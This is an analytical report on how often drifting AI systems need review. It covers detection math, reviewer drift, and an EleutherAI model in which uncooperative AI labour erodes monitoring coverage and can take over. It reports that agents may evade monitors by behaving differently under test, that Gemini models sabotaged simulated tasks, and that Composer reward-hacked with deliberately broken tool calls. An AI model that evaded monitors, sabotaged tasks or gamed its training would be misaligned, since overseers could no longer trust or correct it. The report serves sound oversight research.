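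Even a test with good coverage misses small changes. Nagaraj proves this using the KL divergence between the approved model's answers and the current model's, which is zero when the weights have not changed and varies continuously as they do. So for any detection threshold above zero, the divergence stays below the threshold throughout some region surrounding the approved weights. A more sensitive test shrinks this region but can't eliminate it. The proof does not give the region's size. In a small study, Nagaraj moved the weights of the 24-weight classifier in 20 random directions that barely affected the training loss. The test missed all 20 changes at a distance of 0.01 and caught all 20 at 0.05.

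For the questions in the test, this result is less alarming than it sounds, because a change that stays below the threshold has, by definition, only a small effect on the answers. Small changes also can't add up to a large one on those questions without crossing the threshold, as long as the retailer always compares the current version with the approved one.

However, a small deviation can last because the retailer's CUSUM score tends to fall while x is below about 0.8 points. An assistant that drifted to 0.7 points and stopped could stay there for a long time, breaching the policy on 1.7% of test questions instead of 1%. Doubling the number of reviews wouldn't change this, but tuning the score to a smaller shift and testing more answers would.

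The proof gives no such guarantee for questions outside the test, because their answers could change a great deal while the tested answers hardly change. Nagaraj therefore recommends choosing reference questions that cover as wide a range of inputs as possible, with extra questions where the system makes consequential decisions.

### Reviewers who drift too

Reviewers who score answers by judgement can get used to a drifting system. Suppose the retailer reviews case A every ten days and always corrects the assistant to its reviewers' standard, but that standard moves a tenth of the way towards what they have just seen. On day 10 the assistant has drifted 2 points. The reviewers' standard moves to 0.2, and they correct the assistant to 0.2. On day 20 the assistant is 2.2 points from the original standard, but the reviewers again see a drift of 2 because they now measure from 0.2.

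Every report would show the same deviation and successful correction, while the true peaks rose by 0.2 points each time and reached the limit on day 110. If the team reviewed every five days instead, each review would move the standard half as far, but there would be twice as many reviews. On either schedule, the standard would rise by 0.02 points a day and reach 4 points on day 200. More frequent review reduces how far the peaks rise above the standard, but it does not slow the standard's movement.

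The planted errors that reveal tired reviewers can also reveal a change in the reviewers' standard, if the retailer selects and scores them on the day of approval. The standard has changed if reviewers pass an answer in June that the same team failed in January.

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can drift. If an automatic scorer learned from the same customer ratings as the assistant, both might come to accept forbidden refunds together, and x would stay near zero. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their monitors are agents that can fail, and that a monitor for those monitors raises the same question.

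The retailer can get some protection by using several scorers and taking the median of their results. A single faulty scorer can shift an average by any amount, but the median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the scorers are faulty. With many scorers and normally distributed errors, using the median makes detection about 57% slower because it is noisier than the average. The method also assumes that the scorers don't all fail together, which is doubtful if they run on the same model. An easier precaution is to freeze the scorer. A frozen scorer still makes mistakes, but it makes the same kind of mistake in June as in January, so scores from the two months can be compared.

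### Corrections that might speed drift up

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, goes further and claims that in long conversations between one user and one system, the user's corrections can make drift worse beyond a certain stage. The system interprets each message partly through its own earlier replies, which remain in its context. As these replies accumulate, the current message has less influence on the answer.

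Early on, the user corrects the system often and the corrections work. Later the system seems to understand the user well, so the user corrects it less. In what Yao calls the "critical regime", the system fits new messages into its established interpretation even when they contradict it, and uses corrections to build on that interpretation. In the paper's main example, a tired user repeatedly refuses to write a report. The system treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it, and finally cites the user's continued presence in the chat as evidence of willingness. Yao concludes that a correction slows drift temporarily before the critical regime and may accelerate it afterwards, and that only ending the conversation stops the drift.

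In a review loop, this would mean a negative correction fraction. If each correction enlarged the deviation by 10%, three corrections a month would raise it by a third and thirty would multiply it by 17, so more frequent review would do more harm.

The evidence for the claim is thin. Yao describes the framework as qualitative and based on direct observation of long-term use, and says that no controlled experiment has tested it. The scene with the report is hypothetical. Yao also cites a simulation in which even a perfectly rational user can come to believe something false by talking to a flattering chatbot. This supports the idea that drift doesn't require a careless user, but the simulation doesn't test whether corrections backfire. The conversation experiments by Dongre and colleagues are evidence against the claim, since restating the user's goal reduced the models' divergence, though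 only over about eight turns.

The retailer can test the claim on its own assistant by measuring x shortly before and after each correction. If x regularly rises faster after a correction than before it, the team should stop correcting and restore the approved version. The team should also clear the stored conversations and notes, because the effect Yao describes depends on accumulated text.

### When AI systems build their own overseers

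Drift could do the most damage to oversight where AI systems help to build both their successors and the tools that monitor them. EleutherAI, a research organisation, has published a mathematical model of this situation. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and passes that tendency on to them, while cooperative labour does the opposite. Four quantities largely determine how the balance between them changes:

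- **Leakage.** Cooperative AI systems and human developers sometimes produce uncooperative behaviour by accident. The central estimate is about 6% of their work.
- **Self-propagation.** Each pool reproduces itself in the next generation of systems. The central estimate gives neither pool an advantage.
- **Coverage.** Monitoring catches a share of the misbehaviour, currently put at 50%. People and cooperative AI build monitoring tools and uncooperative AI builds ways round them, while growing automation makes everything harder to observe.
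- **Fix rate.** Developers fix a known fault only some time after they find it. From the scores in Anthropic's published model evaluations, EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months.

Monitoring reduces uncooperative labour only once developers fix what it finds, and by this estimate they have fixed about 28% of current misbehaviour. The model starts with 5% uncooperative labour. In the central case, AI labour overtakes human labour in about a year, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that, and it eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk but concedes that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

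Much of the rise comes from the loss of oversight. If the share of misbehaviour that gets fixed stayed at 28%, the same equations would settle at about 16%. They reach 25% because growing uncooperative labour reduces monitoring coverage, and the share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches falls from a half to about a third.

EleutherAI also calculated how far a single assumption would have to change to keep the uncooperative share below 10%.

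| Assumption | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour | About 30% weaker than that of cooperative labour |
| Monitoring | About three times as much |
| Fix rate | About six times as fast |

Faster fixing soon yields diminishing returns. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves about 8% uncooperative labour, because developers can fix only what monitoring has found. Similarly, correcting breaches sooner doesn't help the retailer with those its test misses. Better starting conditions, such as less leakage from today's human developers, would change the model's early path but not the level at which it settles.

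A fix rate slightly below the central estimate leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative labour. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain quantities at random, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. That proportion fell to 20% when leakage and self-propagation also fluctuated strongly over time. But if only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

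Observed misbehaviour gave some warning in these runs. Of the runs where it was at or below today's level when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those where it was above. But in EleutherAI's words, "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

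The model has serious limits, many of which EleutherAI lists. It treats all current misbehaviour as self-propagating, although most of it isn't. It also assumes that leakage, self-propagation and the fix rate stay constant, and that corrections never hit cooperative labour by mistake. Several of the most important estimates rest on weak proxies. The model works poorly once uncooperative labour becomes common, because it leaves out a large-scale response by developers and active sabotage of cooperative work. The 25% figure is therefore better read as "well above 10%" than as a forecast. The model has no review interval, so nobody can derive a review schedule from it. Its more useful result is that coverage can fall while everyone keeps fixing faults at the usual rate.

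### A faster clock

EleutherAI's model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in days. Fast and slow AI progress then follow the same path, but fast progress covers it in fewer days. The central estimate is that AI labour doubles every five months, with a range of three to seven. A year between reviews would therefore span 2.4 doublings at the central rate and four at the fastest.

The retailer's intervals shrink in the same way. Suppose its engineers start updating the assistant twice as often and each update has the same effect as before. The steady drift per day, the growth rate in case B and the daily variance in case C all double, so each interval lasts half as many days but covers the same number of updates. With instant corrections, the longest interval falls from 20 days to 10 for steady drift and from 15 to 7.5 for random drift. For self-reinforcing drift with 80% corrections,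 the stability threshold falls from 11.6 days to 5.8.

Correction latency is also measured in days, but it doesn't halve unless people work faster. With a two-day latency, the longest interval for steady drift falls from 18 days to 8, and the threshold for self-reinforcing drift falls from 6.7 days to 2.2. Both fall by more than half because the latency now takes up more of the available time.

The speed of progress cancels out of EleutherAI's model only because monitoring and fixing speed up along with everything else. According to the derivation, speed would matter again if a process were tied to calendar time. A committee that meets every Thursday is such a process. The retailer can avoid this problem by scheduling reviews by number of updates, for example one every ten updates, and holding back further updates when a review is late.

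### Where the comparison with a thermostat fails

A thermostat controls a single temperature, but no single number captures a system's values, and correcting one kind of behaviour can make another worse. Suppose each point of correction for forbidden refunds makes the assistant wrongly refuse valid refunds on another 0.25% of questions, and nobody measures this side effect. In case A the team has to remove an average of 0.2 points of drift a day, so wrongful refusals rise by 0.05 points a day and reach 4 points on day 80, whether the team reviews every day or every ten days.

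Nagaraj replies to a similar worry that the mathematics applies to any summary of a model that the operator can measure and declare, such as the small set of weights that updates are allowed to change, and does not need a complete description. Nagaraj and Lee call their two or three risk measures a "deliberate caricature" of a real agent. The escape-time condition still applies to each measured quantity separately, and the review schedule has to suit the one with the shortest safe interval. But the retailer can't conclude from a low x that the assistant's values have stayed the same.

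Another objection is that the formulas depend on growth rates that nobody knows. Nagaraj and Lee agree that measuring escape times and the rates of irreversible events in real systems is the central open problem. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on a figure such as 11.6 days, or on corrections that depend on an accurate forecast. The retailer can still base its review interval on the enforced cap of 0.4 points per update, because it can apply the cap without knowing why x is rising. The comparative results also hold. Latency shortens the safe interval at any growth rate, and a team whose readings rise from one review to the next is reviewing too rarely, correcting too little or facing faster drift than it assumed.

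The approved behaviour may also need to change. Suppose the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, and 3% of the test questions depend on the old rule. The assistant's correct new answers to those questions then count as breaches, so x is 3 points even with no drift. A rollback would restore the outdated policy.

Improved tests can have a similar effect. EleutherAI followed individual models through successive Anthropic evaluations and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise as the testing tools improved, although the models had not changed. When the retailer changes its test, it therefore has to run the new version on the approved assistant before calculating x.

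The results about timing hold as long as the reference stays the same. Control theory doesn't help with choosing the reference, and a well-designed loop will hold an assistant to a bad policy as firmly as to a good one. Whoever sets a new reference should do it before seeing how far the current system has moved. Otherwise, they may approve the drift by choosing a reference that fits it.

The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system may behave differently during a test, whereas a room doesn't get warmer because a thermostat is about to take a reading. Nagaraj and Lee assume the worst case, in which an agent knows the monitoring schedule and shifts its behaviour in the direction the tests detect least well. Monitoring should then be judged by the tests' power against that shift, which may be far below their power against a typical one. Nagaraj and Lee recommend giving each monitor its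 own time slot and scheduling its check at a random moment within the slot. If seven monitors each covered one day of the week, no gap between checks would exceed two days, and the agent couldn't predict the exact times.

Random timing doesn't help if the system recognises the test questions themselves, because every extra review repeats the same misleading result. Artificial tests can make a system look better or worse than it is. EleutherAI cites audits by Google DeepMind in which Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated tasks, but only a fraction of a percent once the auditors made the scenarios more natural. The retailer can reduce the problem by scoring a random sample of real conversations, since nothing in a conversation would show that someone will read it later.

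Regular rollbacks can protect against drift even when the readings are wrong. If the retailer restored the approved version every 20 days whatever the tests showed, case A would stay within its limit even if x always read zero. But the retailer would lose the improvements made in each period. If the approved version already behaved differently under test than in use when it was approved, each rollback would restore a system that nobody has accurately measured.

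## Checking a real review regime against the requirement

An operator can check any review schedule by answering six questions based on the calculations so far. The answers give the longest interval between reviews that still leaves time to catch drift and correct it before it reaches the limit. If the operator can't answer one of the questions, the schedule depends on a guess.

### Six questions

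1. What does each review measure, and with which version does it compare the result? Reviewers should measure behaviour before any filter hides breaches, and the comparison should always include the approved version.
2. How fast could the measurement move? The answer has to be an upper bound, and a cap that engineers enforce on every update is the most reliable one.
3. What is the limit? Someone has to set it before seeing how far the current system has moved.
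4. How many answers does each review examine? This decides how small a shift the reviews can detect, and how many reviews that takes.
5. How long does a correction take, from the measurement to the moment it works? The figure should include the wait for a committee and the slowest release of the past year.
6. What happens if nobody carries out a review?

Operators probably skip the last question most often. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how aviation answers a similar one. DO-330 is the standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use when they certify aircraft software. If a tool changes, its qualification lapses until an impact analysis shows which parts still hold. If only its surroundings change, the qualification still lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. AI governance documents, by contrast,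 usually have no expiry date and stay in force until somebody objects. Zietsman proposes that each one should name the events that end its validity, a date after which it needs renewal anyway, and the person who has to start the renewal. For a review schedule, the equivalent is an approval that lapses when a review doesn't happen, so that the assistant returns to its approved version.

The answers to questions 2 to 5 go into one formula:

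longest interval = (days from a detectable shift to the limit − L) / (1/2 + ln(1/α)/D)

The denominator is the average detection delay, counted in review intervals. Nagaraj and Lee give an upper bound on the sampling interval with the same form, and add the condition that detection must finish before the fault goes away by itself. An assistant that gave forbidden refunds for four days around a holiday and then stopped could do all its damage before the evidence reached the alarm threshold. In one of their illustrations, monitors check a coding agent every second and need about 46 seconds to detect a fault. The fault would reach its limit in 100 seconds and would last 600 seconds if nobody intervened. Their bound allows at most 2.1 seconds between checks, so this operator checks about twice as often as the bound requires.

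### The retailer's figures

The retailer compares the breach rate on its test questions with the approved 1%, and its limit is 4 points. It counts a shift as detectable at 2 points, examines 114 answers per review, accepts a false-alarm level of 1%, and takes two days to make a correction. With these values, the detection delay averages 3.57 intervals.

In case A, x reaches 2 points on day 10 and the limit on day 20. The correction takes two of those ten days, which leaves eight for detection, so reviews can be 8/3.57 = 2.2 days apart. In case B, x doesn't reach 2 points until day 15. Only three days remain for detection, so the retailer has to review about every 20 hours.

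The retailer won't know in advance which case it is in. If it relies on the cap of 0.4 points per daily update, it has to assume that x could reach 2 points on day 5 and 4 points on day 10.

| Step | Case A | Case B | Cap of 0.4 points a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| x reaches 2 points | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 5 |
| x reaches 4 points | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 10 |
| Days left for detection after a two-day correction | 8 | 3 | 3 |
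| Longest interval, 114 answers per review | 2.2 days | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Longest interval, 228 answers per review | 3.9 days | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| Longest interval, 114 answers, one review missed | 1.8 days | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Based on escape time alone, cases A and B would each need a review every 20 days. The full calculation gives nine times as many reviews for case A and 24 times as many for case B. Half of the escape time in case A and three-quarters in case B passes before the shift is large enough to count. Correction takes another two days, and several reviews must fit into the remaining time.

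Doubling the number of answers checked in each review lets the retailer review less often, but it raises the total work in case A from about 51 answers a day to 58. Faster correction saves work: if the retailer keeps its approved version ready and can roll back in 16 hours, the longest interval between reviews rises to 2.6 days in case A and 29 hours in case B.

Case C has no fixed date on which x reaches 2 points, so the retailer can start from the moment x gets there and calculate how soon random movement could carry it the other 2 points. There is a 1% chance of that happening within 3.8 days. The correction takes two of those days, so reviews would have to happen every 12 hours. If the retailer accepts a 10% chance, it can review every two days.

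No committee can meet every 20 hours, so software has to run and score the tests while people deal mainly with the alarms. With reviews this frequent, some earlier corrections will not yet have taken effect, so the team has to subtract those before it orders more, or use only rollbacks.

### How cautious the figures are

The calculation is cautious because it ignores evidence from before x reaches 2 points and treats the shift as staying at 2 points, even though it keeps growing. The retailer's CUSUM benefits from both the early evidence and the growth. If breach counts match their averages, daily reviews in case B raise the alarm on day 15, and the correction takes effect on day 17, when x is 2.6. In case A, reviews every four days would raise the alarm on day 16, and x would be 3.6 when the correction takes effect.

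Testing for a 2-point shift allows a longer review interval than testing for a 1-point or 3-point shift, so this choice does not make the requirement more cautious. If the retailer tested for a 1-point shift in case A, it would start counting on day 5, but each review would provide so little evidence that the interval would shrink to 1.2 days. A 3-point shift is easier to detect but leaves only three days for counting, so the interval would be 1.5 days.

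In other respects the figures are too generous. The 3.57 intervals are an average, and if x stayed at exactly 2 points, the alarm would come too late about four times in ten. To catch such a shift 19 times in 20, the retailer would need about eight reviews in the available time, or daily reviews in case A. Because x keeps growing, the actual risk of a late alarm is much smaller. By a rough calculation, it is below 5% in case A with reviews every two days, and below 12% in case B with daily reviews.

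The formula also assumes accurate scoring and complete corrections, and real reviews rarely have either. On balance, a retailer in case A could probably lengthen the interval somewhat, but one in case B shouldn't make it much longer than a day.

### How often products change

Cursor publishes unusually specific figures on how often it changes its models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The training rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises ones they reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. That change was intended,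 but a reviewer who measured only the distance from the old model would have seen a large drift.

In March 2026, Cursor described a five-hour cycle for Composer that follows the same approach. Jackson and colleagues use billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle. At that pace, Composer could go through about ten versions between two of the retailer's reviews in case A, and about 1,750 in a year.

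Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most other providers release a new model only every few months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of one major release about every 110 days. But the pace is uneven. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later, on 2 September. On 8 October it began sending requests for the older model to the newer one, according to the release records in Mika Facchini's study *Auditing a Moving Target*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

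Models already in use can change during a pause in releases. Facchini found that, according to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter the output of an unchanged model. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. A customer who counted only named releases would have missed both kinds of change.

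### How often anyone examines them

The most detailed proposal for outside reviewers comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They match the frequency of examination to the speed of change:

- Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors examine them in depth once or twice a year.
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents each trigger a review.
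- The behaviour of deployed systems, their configuration and their users' habits change fastest, so software monitors them continuously and raises an alert when they leave the certified range.

Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to list the conditions under which they apply, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid automatically when a material change occurs. They concede that there is no agreed definition of a material change. The retailer's cap on each update is one possible definition, and medical regulation has a similar approach. Zietsman cites the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans, in which a manufacturer defines beforehand how its algorithm may change and what performance would trigger a new submission.

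An in-depth audit can't serve as the regular measurement in a fast loop. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the level of today's best practice takes from several weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. In case A or B, the assistant would pass its limit before the auditors finished.

Gomez and colleagues consider audits by a company's own staff or contractors, reporting to its board. They compare annual, semi-annual or quarterly, ad hoc, and continuous audits. They judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays fastest, because ways of getting round its safeguards keep improving, and that assurance about who may approve a release decays slowest. An annual audit can therefore be enough for the approval process but too infrequent for the model.

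Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, these reports assess the safety of its models at the time of publication. The August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of its models and a review before internal deployment. The arrangement therefore has periodic, event-based and automated parts, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

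The standard for judging risk also changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. To tell whether risk rose between two reports, a reader has to apply the same thresholds to both.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, but Gomez and colleagues note that it leaves companies to decide how to organise that assurance. Deadlines for reporting incidents start to run only once somebody has noticed an incident, so they can shorten the time after detection but not the time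 before it.

| What happens | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor updates Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain |
| Cursor updates Composer | As often as every 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Google releases the next Flash model | After 20 days, in summer 2026 | Facchini |
| Companies release major models | About every 110 days (2024 figure) | Gomez and colleagues |
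| Cursor tests Composer | Before each new version | Jackson and colleagues |
| Software monitors deployed behaviour | Continuously (proposed) | Brundage and colleagues |
| Internal auditors examine a company | From continuously to once a year (options) | Gomez and colleagues |
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | GovAI |
| Outside auditors examine governance and security | Every 6 to 12 months (proposed) | Brundage and colleagues |
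| New York employers commission a bias audit | A result counts for up to a year | Facchini |

### What happened to a year-old audit

Facchini tested whether an audit result lasts a year. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and name, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, using 248,400 calls in total.

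By the following September, the providers had retired two of the four models in the first audit, and the hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it identical prompts. The advantage it gave to graduates of elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared.

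The evidence for these changes is good but not overwhelming. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini also didn't record in 2025 which model the provider reported serving, so the claim that GPT-4.1 produced the first set of answers rests on the code that requested it. Whatever the cause, the 2025 figures no longer described what a customer got by calling that name.

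The four models' successors also differed from them. DeepSeek's old model had given funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates between the two groups rose from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who relied on the old report would have looked for bias in the amounts awarded rather than in who got funded. For three of the four pairs, a year had passed between the two measurements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of time.

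The general bias persisted through all these changes, and every model favoured elite graduates in all sixteen runs on the same pitch. Facchini concludes that language models as a class have this bias, but that the evidence about its size applies only to one model on one date. A regulator who wants to know whether such models favour elite graduates can therefore rely on an audit for longer than an employer who needs to know by how much.

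Providers are not bound to warn anyone. Their documentation, which they can edit at any time, states notice periods ranging from none to six months for retiring a generally available model. In both cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six.

Facchini recommends that regulators tie new audits to changes in the model, and that providers attach a version record to every response. This would work for replaced models, because providers publish replacement dates. It would work less well when a provider changes how it runs the same model, because providers usually don't publish the dates of those changes. An operator that buys a model therefore still needs to run its own tests on a fixed schedule.

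### Where there is a gap, and where nobody can tell

Annual audits are too infrequent for models that a provider controls, whatever the rate of drift. If the provider withdraws a model eight months after its audit, the audit doesn't describe the system in use for the rest of the year. More frequent testing would help, but the operator also has to find out when the model changes.

Cursor's testing is frequent enough to meet even the strictest requirement in the retailer's table. If each test of a new Composer version supplied as much evidence as the retailer's 114 answers, the average detection delay would be about 18 hours. But Jackson and colleagues describe the tests as a check that a new version isn't worse than the previous one. If that is the only comparison, a slow drift could pass every test. Besides the clarifying questions, they describe a second exploit, in which Composer learned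 to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training discarded those examples without penalising them. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They don't report how long either exploit lasted or how much it changed behaviour between versions, so an outsider can't calculate an escape time.

Anthropic's reporting interval of three to six months would be much too long for an assistant that drifted like the retailer's, but a released model whose weights stay fixed may drift far more slowly. Facchini's repeat audit offers a little evidence that behaviour can still change within one reporting period. Over five weeks between September and October 2026, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The cause of Claude's change is unknown, and an investment bias is a poor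 proxy for the catastrophic risks that the Risk Reports cover. Whether the reports come often enough depends mostly on how well the automated monitoring works between them.

Two readings a year apart, like those of GPT-4.1, show that a model changed but not when. They fit a slow drift and a single jump equally well, and the two call for different review schedules. A company could find out which occurred in its own system by recording the deviation from the approved version at every update. For each correction, it would also need to record when the shift began, when the reviews established it, and when the fix started to work. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an operator whose system is close to the boundary should have to state the inequality its safety depends on and defend it. These records would let the operator do so with measurements that a regulator could check.
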